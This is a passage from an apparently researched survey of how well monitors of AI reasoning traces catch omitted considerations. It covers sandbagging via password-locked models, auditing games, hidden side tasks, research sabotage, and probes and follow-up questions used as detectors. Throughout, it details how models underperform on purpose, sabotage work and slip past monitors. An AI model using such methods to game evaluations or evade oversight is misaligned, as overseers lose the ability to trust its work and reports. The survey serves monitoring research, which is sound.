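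Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested one method on both trained and natural behaviours. They retrained a small part of a model on blatant examples of a behaviour and measured how fully the model adopted it. Models that already had the behaviour in hidden form adopted it more readily than their controls. The same was true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, without having been trained to do so. Retraining 5% of its adjustable weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as full retraining did. For two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model, the figure was zero. Trained and natural tendencies therefore share at least one measurable property, though it concerns how easily a behaviour spreads, not what a reasoning trace leaves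 out.

### The missing organism

Each organism of omission described so far solves a puzzle, completes a side task or denies a defect, and its trace doesn't mention how or why. None was built to skip a consideration altogether, and searches of the research literature up to early December 2026 found no organism trained to do this in its reasoning.

The closest example is Risk Omission, one of Kane and colleagues' model organisms. It warns users about clear dangers in their requests unless the system prompt indicates that nobody will review the response. The matched control always warns them, and ten standard attempts to expose the behaviour got the same results from both models. The organism's warnings in other settings show that it can recognise the dangers, so it does well on ability as well as on having a control.

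But Kane and colleagues trained the model to leave warnings out of its answers, and a missing warning doesn't show whether the model recognised the danger and concealed it or never considered it. A test of skipped considerations needs to separate these two cases as far as possible.

For the prescription test, a team could train the organism on cases in which both the trace and the prescription ignore drug interactions, and train the control on the same patients with interactions taken into account. The organism should then prescribe drug A equally often whether or not the patient takes the dangerous medicine. If it prescribes drug A less often to patients who take the medicine, it is still using the interaction without mentioning it in the trace. It should also still answer correctly when asked directly whether the two are safe together, which would show that the training left its knowledge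 intact. Passing both checks would rule out the two most likely mistakes, that the organism still uses the interaction or has lost its knowledge of it, but would not prove that it never noticed the interaction.

Even this organism would cover only part of what models not trained to omit reasoning do, because it would always have the relevant fact already. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tests whether models look for evidence of a risk. Among four leading models, those that checked most often did not necessarily stop most often after finding a problem. Whether they checked depended mostly on how severe the harm would be and how much effort the check took, and much less on how likely the harm was. The reasons they gave did not reliably show what had influenced their decisions.

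A model can therefore skip a consideration by never reading the information that would raise it. Testers could reproduce this in the prescription test by keeping the patient's list of medicines in a separate file and recording whether the model opens it. If the model never opens the file, its trace may leave out nothing that it read, and a monitor would have to notice that it should have read more.

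## What sandbagging and sabotage benchmarks measure

Until someone builds a model that skips considerations, a developer who wants labelled cases can use existing tests in which a model holds back its ability or works against its user. Whether those cases can show that a monitor notices omissions depends partly on how testers label them. If testers rely on what the trace says, they either leave out a silent run, where the trace doesn't mention the behaviour, or automatically count it as a miss. If they use another source, such as a second score or a log of commands, the monitor can get credit for catching a silent run. But it may have caught the run by spotting something visible, such as a strange command, rather than by noticing an omission, so the result also depends on what the testers planted.

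### Password-locked models

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that it has the ability and isn't using it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) calls an ability hidden when some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the tester doesn't know which one. By that definition, showing that a model lacks an ability is very hard, because an untried prompt might always bring it out. Password-locked models avoid this problem because the people who build them choose the prompt that unlocks the ability.

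To make one, researchers train a strong model on two sets of examples:

- ordinary questions, each followed by an answer from a much weaker model
- questions of the same kind with a password before and after them, each followed by a strong answer

The trained model then answers like the weaker one unless it sees the password. In one version, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor code of Pythia-1B, a model about a seventh of its size. Anyone with the password can run a test with and without it and take the difference between the scores as the hidden ability.

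Greenblatt and colleagues studied how to recover hidden ability, so their experiments had no monitor. Training on correct demonstrations usually recovered the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When many of the demonstrations were wrong, the model stayed below its full ability no matter how many the team used.

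A password labels the whole model, but a monitor that reads one trace at a time needs a label for each answer. As with matched pairs, comparing scores with and without the password doesn't show which wrong answers the lock caused. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by running each question many times with the password and keeping only the questions the model nearly always gets right.

### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

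*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested whether people can pick out password-locked models. A red team of three or four people trained five models, some to sandbag and some to behave honestly, and a blue team of the same size tried to identify the sandbaggers. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. An honest model had to stay within 5 points of the model it came from. The red team could also give any model odd habits to confuse the blue team.

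The blue team received the models and their results on tasks ranging from science questions to hacking challenges, and estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every honest one, with clear evidence.

In phase one the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In phase two it had another 80 and could also train the models. It got no feedback on its results between the phases.

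| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, phase one | Probability of sandbagging, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on a wide range of tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges with tools | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
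| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team therefore classified one model of five correctly in phase one and two in phase two. (Its estimates probably exaggerate its confidence, because the rules rewarded figures of 90% or more.)

Most of the phase one mistakes were false alarms. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, and the blue team already had the original small model as a trusted reference. The team mistook Yew's incompetence for sandbagging because it expected more from a model of that apparent size and was suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed.

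The blue team made the opposite mistake with Cedar. The red team had trained Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, so it made the kind of errors a small model makes. In one question, Cedar had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. It got 11 with the password and 8 without it, while the small model got 6. A reader who knows the answer can see that 8 is wrong, but nothing in the working shows that Cedar could have done better. The blue team wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed.

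Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. The blue team estimated a 75% probability that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking challenges, where it was, but a 92% probability on a set of reasoning questions, where it wasn't.

### Why one demonstration helped and misled

In phase two, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct solution from a stronger model. A single solution can't teach much about a whole subject, so a large gain suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar's scores rose above what it achieved with its password, and the gains were larger on tasks where it had been holding back more.

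But a demonstration may also bring out ability that an honest model doesn't show by default. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the blue team still believed it was sandbagging there. The trusted reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning questions. Scores on tic-tac-toe often rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain, which would tend to inflate any model's gain.

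The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking challenge. Training on other tasks didn't change Oak's hacking score, so the team lowered its estimate and misjudged Oak. Later analysis found that one demonstration of the right kind would have raised that score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training doesn't measure how much a model was holding back.

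Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. If training also improves an honest model, then improvement after training doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. This is a problem for someone trying to detect sandbagging, but not for a developer who only wants to know what a model can do.

The researchers acknowledge that the game is limited as a test of reading traces. Cedar and Oak learned in training when and how to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it during the test, and a monitor could not catch them by finding such reasoning in the trace. A model that had to decide during a test whether to sandbag might be easier to catch, because it might write the decision down, or harder, because it might adapt to the tester's methods. In an easier trial game, one of the two sandbaggers had learned to underperform from instructions to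 do so, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. The blue team caught one sandbagger in that game, moderately suspected the other and raised no false alarms.

The game also can't give reliable rates, because it had only ten models across both phases and one blue team. In each phase of the final game, the team caught one of two sandbaggers, which is compatible with a true recall from about 1% to 99%. Tossing a coin for each of the five models would get no more than one right about 19% of the time, so even the phase one result is weak evidence that the team did worse than chance.

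Simpler checks can also wrongly flag honest models. Cooney and colleagues asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about whether they sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary model from which the red team made Cedar and Oak, wrongly said yes to three of them, and Llama-3.1-8B to six. Three other open models correctly said no every time. Detectors that read activations can make a similar mistake. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that theirs flagged about 99% of examples from models with harmless extra training.

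### When the trace supplies the label

The password lets testers count silent sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, October 2026) used a definition of sandbagging that can leave out silent cases. The researchers gave the open model Kimi K2.6 ordinary data-analysis questions, with a system prompt that told it to underperform secretly on tests of dangerous abilities. Each question came with a note presenting it as part of such a test.

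The team counted an answer as sandbagging only if it was wrong and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged from the full transcript, including the trace, that the error was deliberate. They used only questions that Kimi had answered correctly without the note. Kimi sandbagged on 43% of these questions when given the note, and on 96% after the team trained it on fictional documents that made the note more believable. Without the note, it never sandbagged.

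The definition suits their purpose of finding out whether a model is willing to sandbag, because it keeps honest mistakes out of the count. But it would be a poor way to label cases for testing a monitor. If Kimi made a deliberate error in a calculation and wrote nothing about its reason, the judge would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, and the case would not be counted. Some cases with no stated reason could still be counted, for example if the trace reached the right answer and Kimi then submitted a different one. However, as with the traces that Cooney and colleagues kept, the remaining cases would be the easiest for a similar model to catch.

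The exclusion can't make much difference to the 96%, since only 4% of answers are left. It could matter more for the 43%, because the remaining 57% may include deliberate errors that the judge took for honest ones. To find out, testers could have Kimi answer the same questions many times without the note and compare its error rates with and without the note.

Xiong and colleagues also made the monitor's verdict depend on the trace, but in a different way. Their sandbagging prompt threatened a model with deletion if it showed advanced knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. They instructed the monitor to check whether the trace cited the threat, or the need to hide knowledge, as a reason for the answer. A monitor that follows this instruction can't catch a model that sandbags without stating either reason in its trace, even if the answer looks suspicious.

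### Scores below chance

Psychologists test for faked memory problems by comparing a patient's score with chance, which requires no account of the patient's reasoning. On questions with ten options, someone who knows none of the answers should get about 10% right. A score well below that over hundreds of questions suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on three small language models in April. He told them to underperform on 500 questions in each of four subjects and to answer with a single letter, so there was no reasoning trace to read. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

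Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. The third, Llama-3-8B, got worse, but largely because it favoured two options in the middle of the list, E and F. On physics questions where E was correct, it was about 33 points more accurate when told to underperform. The other two models could avoid right answers when given the clearer task of picking the least likely option, and one of them scored as low as 2.4%.

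Larger models might follow the original instruction by avoiding right answers, and the method would then work on them. But it can't catch a model like Cedar, which imitates a weaker model and gets roughly that model's score. A score far below chance would be strong evidence of sandbagging, but an ordinary low score would be almost no evidence of honesty. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), instead looks for unusual patterns in the positions of a model's answers. It points out that a sufficiently capable model could imitate an honest pattern too.

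### Side tasks and hidden objectives

In a sabotage test, the label is usually based on what the agent did. In January 2026, METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, which tests whether a monitor notices that an agent is doing something besides its assigned work. The agent gets a main task and a side task, and is told to do the side task discreetly. The six main tasks include looking up how many people voted in an Austrian election, and the nine side tasks include counting the odd numbers in a short list and copying a line of text into a file.

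The monitor sees the main task and the transcript, but not the agent's instructions for the side task. It estimates the probability that the agent was pursuing a task other than the main one. METR calculated the catch rates from runs in which the agent completed the side task, so a monitor can get credit for catching a run even if the agent's reasoning never mentions that task.

METR set each monitor's threshold so that it would falsely flag 5% of runs in which the agent had only a main task. There were about 120 such runs, so roughly six of them determine the threshold. This makes the results noisy, and in the worst cases METR's interval for a single agent-monitor pair was about 50 points wide.

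For GPT-5 as the agent, monitors caught an average of 52% of completed side tasks without seeing its reasoning and 80% when they could see it, a gain of 28 points. At 5% false alarms, those rates correspond to g-mean² scores of about 0.49 and 0.76. The summary at the top of METR's post gives a gain of more than 50 points, which seems to be left over from an earlier version of the comparison. METR originally reported 39% and 92%, changed these to 30% and 88% later in January, and corrected them to 52% and 80% in July.

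For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the catch rate rose only from 72% to 78%. The smaller gain doesn't show that Claude's reasoning is less informative, because the monitors could read only summaries of it and the two agents' results cover different sets of runs.

With no reasoning to read, the monitors still caught 52% of the cases from what the agent wrote and did, so the side tasks often leave evidence outside the reasoning. The monitors also fairly often noticed an unrelated action but decided it wasn't suspicious enough to flag. Practice at noticing omissions wouldn't help in those cases, because the monitor had already found the evidence.

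METR considers some side tasks unfair to the monitor because the agent can do nearly all the work internally. In future versions, it wants to separate two abilities. One is changing the computer system without being caught, though a perfect monitor could in principle always detect such a change. The other is silent computation, which may leave no observable effect. METR gives sandbagging as an example of behavior that a transcript may not reveal.

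SHADE-Arena, a 2025 benchmark, gives the agent a harmful side task to carry out while doing the user's work. *How Intervention History Changes AI Agent Sabotage on Subsequent Tasks* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives examples such as sharing private data with an outsider or weakening a security control. The agent has a hidden scratchpad for its reasoning. The testers assign the side task, so they know what it is without reading the reasoning, and a monitor can catch the agent by its actions.

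Some sabotage tests measure only how the model behaves, not whether a monitor catches it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company. The testers vary the purpose of the research, and whether it could lead to the model's replacement, to see when the model sabotages the work. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) ran Gemini models through 17 simulated jobs and found misbehaviour in about 2% to 3% of runs, much of it due to overeagerness.

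### Sabotaged research

Research gives a saboteur more ways to do harm by omission, since a deliberately weak experiment can look like an honest but mediocre one. In 2025 Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* tested this on 16 machine learning tasks, such as building a program to classify book reviews. The testers told a model to lower the quality of its result and removed its private planning from the transcript. A monitor then rated how suspicious the transcript looked, without seeing the final score.

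The testers knew which runs had instructions to sandbag, and kept only those that scored below the model's usual average. A monitor could therefore get credit for flagging a run even if the model's reasoning never mentioned sandbagging. The monitors didn't see the score, which made the test more realistic, because in new research nobody knows how well an honest attempt would have done. They caught few of the sandbagged runs at an acceptable false alarm rate. But all the models were from the Claude 3 generation, so the result doesn't show what current monitors can do.

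*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) used newer models and a more capable saboteur. An expert human researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them aiming to reach a wrong conclusion. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones, with a list of the 33 flaws the researcher had introduced.

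Twenty-five human auditors then conducted 104 audits of up to 90 minutes each. They could read the final report, the code and a log of commands and file changes, but not the researcher's thoughts. They could also use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

The auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged records from honest ones. Their AUROC, the probability that a sabotaged record gets a higher suspicion rating than an honest one, was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With a rating threshold of 54%, they caught 51% of the sabotaged records and falsely flagged 31% of the honest ones. Their g-mean², the share of sabotaged records caught multiplied by the share of honest records not flagged, was 0.35. With a threshold of 30%, they caught 82% and falsely flagged 73%, which lowered their g-mean² to 0.22, below the 0.25 for random guessing.

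Shenoy and colleagues also asked the auditors to say what was wrong. An auditor got full credit only for a diagnosis precise enough that the proposed correction would fix the flaw. The drug-interaction test proposed earlier similarly requires a monitor to name the interaction. Auditors earned full credit in 17% of the cases where they had the chance to identify a flaw. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none of the five noticed either of the other two major flaws.

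Claude Fable 5.1 did somewhat better, although it couldn't run experiments. It had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of flaws. GPT-6 Astra had a similar AUROC, 0.74, and identified 26%. With only ten experiments, chance could still explain the models' lead over the human auditors.

This study comes closer than SHUSHCAST or SHADE-Arena to testing omissions. Its definition of sabotage includes choosing a poor design and leaving out results. In one example of a major flaw, the researcher skipped an available step, so the experiment missed a real effect. But the 17% covers missing steps and added errors together, so it doesn't show which kind the auditors found harder. One person, who knew the honest results in advance, also created all the flaws, and another saboteur might leave out more or less.

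### An overt saboteur

Anthropic's own audit went much better than these results might suggest. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three versions of a Claude model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work, with two benign versions as controls. An automated agent followed the company's usual pre-release procedure to produce about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results.

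The auditor classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that the three saboteurs were sabotaging and less than 50% suspicion of the two benign models. The automated agent alone singled out only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote a summary. The human auditor found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

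Treutlein and colleagues give the overtness of the sabotage as their main limitation. The models sometimes took openly destructive actions or wrote that they intended sabotage, and the team had not trained them to hide it. The team suggests subtle underperformance as a harder test for future audits. The difference between five out of five here and one or two out of five in the auditing game is probably due largely to differences in what there was to find, although the methods and models also differed.

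### Extra actions and missing checks

Most of these tests can credit a monitor for flagging a trace that never mentions the sandbagging or sabotage, but in the sabotage tests the monitor can usually find other evidence.

| Test | Source of the label | Can a silent trace count as a hit? | Other evidence available to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, auditing game | Higher score with a password | Yes, for a whole model | Wrong answers like those of a small model |
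| Haroen and colleagues | Wrong answer that a judge finds deliberate | Only if the judge infers the intent | The answer itself |
| Xiong and colleagues | Comparison with a prompt that has no threat | No | None that the monitor may use |
| SHUSHCAST | Completed side task | Yes | Commands and files unrelated to the main task |
| SHADE-Arena | Objective assigned by the testers | Yes | The harmful action |
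| Shenoy and colleagues | The saboteur's list of flaws | Yes | Report, code and log |
| Treutlein and colleagues | The models' training | Yes | Destructive actions |

A monitor can detect an extra action by checking whether each command in the log belongs to the job. Suppose an agent writes a prescription and also copies the patient's file to another folder. The copy will stand out even if the trace never mentions it. But if the agent writes the prescription without checking for drug interactions, this method won't reveal the omission, because every command in the log belongs to the job.

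SHUSHCAST's instructions tell the monitor to look for work on other tasks and not to count an agent that simply refuses to do its assigned task. A monitor could follow them perfectly without checking whether the agent had done everything it should. The monitor's 80% catch rate therefore doesn't show how often it would notice a missing safety check. That rate is probably lower, since Fox and colleagues' judges caught visible errors in clinical notes much more often than omissions.

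In the benchmark from *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D*, agents work on machine learning problems and either sabotage the code, for instance by planting a backdoor, or sandbag, which means deliberately performing below their ability. Monitors detected code sabotage well, but the results suggest that sandbagging was harder to detect. This fits the idea that added content is easier to notice than withheld effort. The comparison is rough, though, because an agent can also lower its performance by adding something harmful to its code.

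These benchmarks remain useful for the threats they were built to test. An agent has to act to steal a password or disable a security control, and a monitor that catches such actions is worth having. The only objection is to using their scores as evidence that the monitor would also notice inaction. OpenAI's Flaky Tools is a closer test of whether it would.

A monitor can still detect a missing check if it has a standard to compare the log with, such as the lists of files to review that Smyth and colleagues had. Research rarely comes with such a list. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model better at reasoning, but the improvement comes entirely from longer answers. The agent never considers this explanation. Its code is correct, its figures are accurate and its report follows from them. An auditor could check every line and find no mistake unless they thought of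 the effect of length.

Testers could turn this into a planted case. They would prepare one dataset in which answer length explains the whole improvement, and a control set in which the answers are equally long and the improvement is real. Agents would then analyse both without being told to sabotage the work. The testers would keep the runs in which the log shows no check on length and the report attributes the improvement to the training method. They would credit a monitor on the first dataset only if it named length as the missing check, and would count a flag about length on the control set as a false alarm.

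## Whether checks beyond reading the trace find what it leaves out

An auditor who suspects that longer answers explain an apparent improvement can rerun the analysis with answers of equal length. This check doesn't depend on what the agent wrote, but somebody has to think of length first. Testers can also get evidence from outside the trace by questioning the model afterwards, reading its internal activations or giving the monitor the right answer. Similarly, training on one demonstration can bring out an ability that a sandbagging model withholds. The omissions each check can find depend largely on what it needs in advance.

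| Check | What it needs in advance | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning cases with one fact changed | A candidate fact and many similar cases | The model's decisions on average |
| Follow-up question | A suspicion to ask about, or a broad question | One answer |
| Activation probe | Labelled examples and access to the model's internals | One answer |
| Reference answer | The right answer to the case | One answer |

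### Rerunning cases with one fact changed

In the matched pairs described so far, a person chose the fact to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model propose the facts instead. They looked for unstated influences on seven models' decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. For loans, their pipeline works like this:

1. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each.
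2. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes attributes that might affect approval, such as religion or a formal writing style.
3. The pipeline edits applications to make pairs that differ in one attribute. Another model rejects attributes whose edits also change something else, which removed 42% of the candidates.
4. The pipeline drops any attribute that the model under test already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. Copying the attribute from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.
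5. The model decides both versions of each pair, and the pipeline collects the pairs in which the decision flips. It drops the attribute if the traces cite it in more than 30% of those pairs.
6. A statistical test, McNemar's test, compares the number of flips in each direction. The pipeline adds more applications until the result is clear or it runs out.

McNemar's test ignores every pair in which both versions got the same decision. If adding the attribute turns *b* rejections into approvals and *c* approvals into rejections, the test statistic is:

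(b − c)² / (b + c)

An attribute with no effect should produce about as many flips one way as the other, so a large imbalance suggests a real influence. Testing many attributes would produce some large imbalances by chance, so the pipeline requires stronger evidence for each attribute when it tests more of them.

The pipeline found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, the applications differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation. In the trace for the rejected version, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, while in the trace for the approved version, it decided that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across all flipped decisions, the traces cited religion 12.4% of the time.

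That figure may make the model look less open than it was. Over 2,500 applications, 3.7 points is a net difference of about 92 decisions. The strength of the statistical result implies about 350 flipped pairs in all, roughly 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. The model decided each version only once, so many of these flips could be due to chance, in which case the trace had no religious influence to disclose. If religion decided only the surplus of 92, and all of the 43 or so mentions came from those pairs, the model disclosed religion's influence nearly half the time, but the true rate could also be much lower. The pipeline gives good evidence that religion affected the decisions, but weaker evidence of how often the traces left it out.

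To check the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed another model, Gemma 3 27B, to favour or disfavour certain attributes. The pipeline found 85% of the biases that they told the model to keep secret, and it correctly excluded all of those that the model disclosed. It missed the other 15% because the software that searches for mentions mistook ordinary financial terms for references to the attribute.

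The pipeline can also miss a bias when a model mentions an attribute but denies that it matters. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. A dismissal counts as a mention, so the pipeline would exclude the attribute even if it had changed the decision. The pipeline also tests only the attributes that a model proposes after reading 30 applications. In five runs on the same loan task, it found a gender bias every time but a bias towards proficient English speakers only four times. People can add attributes, but they have to think of them first, as testers have to think of omissions to plant.

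Like OpenAI's intervention tests, this method finds influences that a model doesn't state, but not considerations that it skips. If a model ignores a drug interaction, the pipeline drops the interaction as having no effect. Someone who knows the interaction should matter could treat the same result as a warning.

Like any matched-pair comparison, the pipeline can't show what decided a single loan application, but its results could help direct a monitor's attention. A monitor given the finding that religion affects this model's loan decisions can examine more closely how the trace treats an applicant's debts.

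### Asking the model afterwards

OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their answers, keeping the original prompt, trace and answer in the conversation. Some questions named a suspected influence, such as whether the model had made meaningful use of the hint, while others asked more broadly, for example, whether it had done anything sketchy. The monitor then read the model's new reasoning and reply.

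On average across the evaluation suite and four reasoning models, the follow-up questions made the models easier to monitor, especially when a model's original reasoning was brief. Asking repeatedly and giving the monitor all the new traces helped further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the replies, so the models revealed more in their new reasoning than they told the user. OpenAI tried only a few questions and calls the results preliminary.

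OpenAI also points out that a developer can save computing power by questioning the model only when a case needs a closer look. That works less well for omissions, because a fluent trace that leaves out a drug interaction gives nobody a reason to look closer. To catch such omissions, a developer would have to question the model about every answer or a random sample.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), eleven models answered multiple-choice questions that contained a hint towards a wrong option. Their responses mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials, but when Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4% of cases. Mehta concludes that the models had noticed the hints and chosen not to report them.

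The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the question about the hint came in the same conversation as the hint itself. A model that had paid no attention to the hint could look back, find it and truthfully report it. Every test question also contained a hint, so a model that always said yes would have been right every time.

Testers would need to ask the same follow-up about questions without hints. Mehta ran a similar control for a different method, in which the models were told beforehand to look for hints and report them. They reported a hint in 68.2% of the trials that had none. This shows how readily models can report an influence that isn't there, though the false alarm rate for follow-up questions could be much lower. The advance instructions also lowered accuracy by 15.9 points and made the models follow the misleading hints more often.

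Asking about a skipped consideration, such as a drug interaction, may introduce it into the model's reasoning for the first time. The reply could still give the doctor a useful warning, but only if the doctor thinks to ask about interactions. A broader question, such as what the model might have overlooked, doesn't require the doctor to think of interactions, but the model then has to identify something it missed the first time.

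### Reading internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its internal activations. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. Three small open models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion. The researchers labelled a model's reasoning as motivated by the hint if the model switched to the hinted option, and as merely in agreement if it would have chosen that option anyway. They removed traces that mentioned the hint, so the experiment directly tests whether probes can detect a hint's influence when the trace omits it.

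A monitor based on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, received the prompt, trace and answer, and a description of how the hint had been inserted. A probe applied at the end of the trace beat this monitor on all three models, though only narrowly on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe applied before the model had written anything did about as well as the monitor with the whole trace.

Much of the probes' advantage could come from the choice of monitor. GPT-5-nano is far weaker than the models a developer would use for an important check. The probes had also learned from labelled answers to thousands of questions, while the monitor had only its instructions. To test whether the activations contain evidence that the text lacks, the researchers would need to compare the probes with a strong monitor and with a text classifier trained on the same labels.

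The probes may also have learned to detect the model's uncertainty rather than the hint's influence. A model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to switch when it sees an expert's opinion, so a probe could do well this way. That would also explain why the probe worked before the model had started to reason.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* recommends monitoring activations for cases where neither the thinking text nor the answer acknowledges a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin's results make this look promising, but their models had at most 8 billion parameters and their hints were explicit. Outside testers also usually can't access the activations of commercial models.

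When a trace skips a consideration, a probe would have to show whether the model had represented the missing fact at all. Mirtaheri and Belkin came close to this when they trained probes to identify the option a hint pointed to. On one set of questions, a probe on Qwen-3-8B was 99% accurate at the start of the trace, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% accurate near the end. Probes could often recover the hinted option even when the model didn't choose it.

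A similar probe for drug interactions might help distinguish a model that never represented the danger from one that represented it but left it out of the trace. Finding the interaction in the activations wouldn't show that the model had used it in its reasoning. Testers would also need labelled examples of drug interactions to train the probe, so they would have to know in advance what kind of omission they were looking for.

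### Giving the monitor the right answer

In OpenAI's health test with missing evidence, the monitor receives both the trace and the correct diagnosis. A reference answer like this gives the monitor the correct conclusion, but not the reasoning that should lead to it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reference answer helps a monitor find errors in reasoning.

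One study collected 237 solutions that three leading models had written to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no errors in the reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

Eight monitors read the solutions with and without a reference answer described as certainly correct. The reference raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. But nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong answer, where recall rose by 30 points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, recall fell by 8 points, which could be chance.

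A monitor can benefit from the reference without checking any reasoning. A rule that flagged every solution whose answer differed from the reference would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888, which is higher than the average monitor's. But it would miss all 24 solutions that contained an error and still reached the right answer.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors false references, which presented the wrong answers in 82 solutions as certainly correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than with the true reference, and 39 points less often than with no reference. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had located the first error exactly without a reference, it accepted the solution when given the false one. Capable monitors were also misled. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest in the group, flagged 83% of the solutions without a reference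 but only 19% with the false one.

A false reference that contradicted a sound solution had the opposite effect, raising flags by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged solutions, monitors complained about a particular step in the middle of the reasoning. A specific complaint is therefore not good evidence that a monitor found a fault by reading the argument.

The study measures how well monitors find visible errors, since Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as a false step. But the shortcut would also work in a test of omissions. In the invented prescription test, a monitor that knew drug A was wrong could flag all 40 dangerous prescriptions, including the 15 with silent traces, without noticing what any trace left out. Requiring the monitor to name the interaction would help, though knowing the right answer would still make the interaction easier to guess.

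A reference answer can't help detect an unstated influence when the model's answer is right, as in the thyroid diagnoses that depended on the patient's sex. In most real use, nobody has the right answer yet, so there is no reference to check against. Benchmark answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged the published answer to be wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

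### Nine tasks that are hard to judge from the trace

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks in 2026 to compare these methods with ordinary monitoring. They chose tasks on which a monitor based on GPT-5.2 did poorly. They also tested probes and a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the trace. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a later version of the work, adds human reviewers. Both the reviewers and leading models with carefully tuned prompts often did no better than chance.

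Most of the tasks don't concern omitted reasoning, however.

| What the method has to judge | Does it concern omitted reasoning? |
|---|---|
| Whether the user's stated opinion changed the answer | Yes, where the trace doesn't acknowledge the opinion |
| Whether a professor's suggestion changed the answer | Yes, where the trace doesn't acknowledge the suggestion |
| Whether the model is about to stop reasoning | No, it predicts behaviour |
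| Whether a frustrated model will use a command to delete itself | No, it predicts behaviour |
| Whether a trace will raise or lower the confidence the model later reports | No, it predicts behaviour |
| Whether the answer is unusual for this model and question | No, it compares the trace with reruns |
| Whether the trace is unusually long for this model and question | No, it compares the trace with reruns |
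| How settled the answer is partway through the trace | No, it estimates the model's confidence |
| Which sentences a shortened trace should keep | No, it measures which reasoning affects later text |

None of the nine tasks requires identifying skipped considerations, so chance performance on the whole set would be weak evidence that monitors miss omissions. For example, failing to tell whether a model usually writes longer traces is not the same as overlooking a missing reason.

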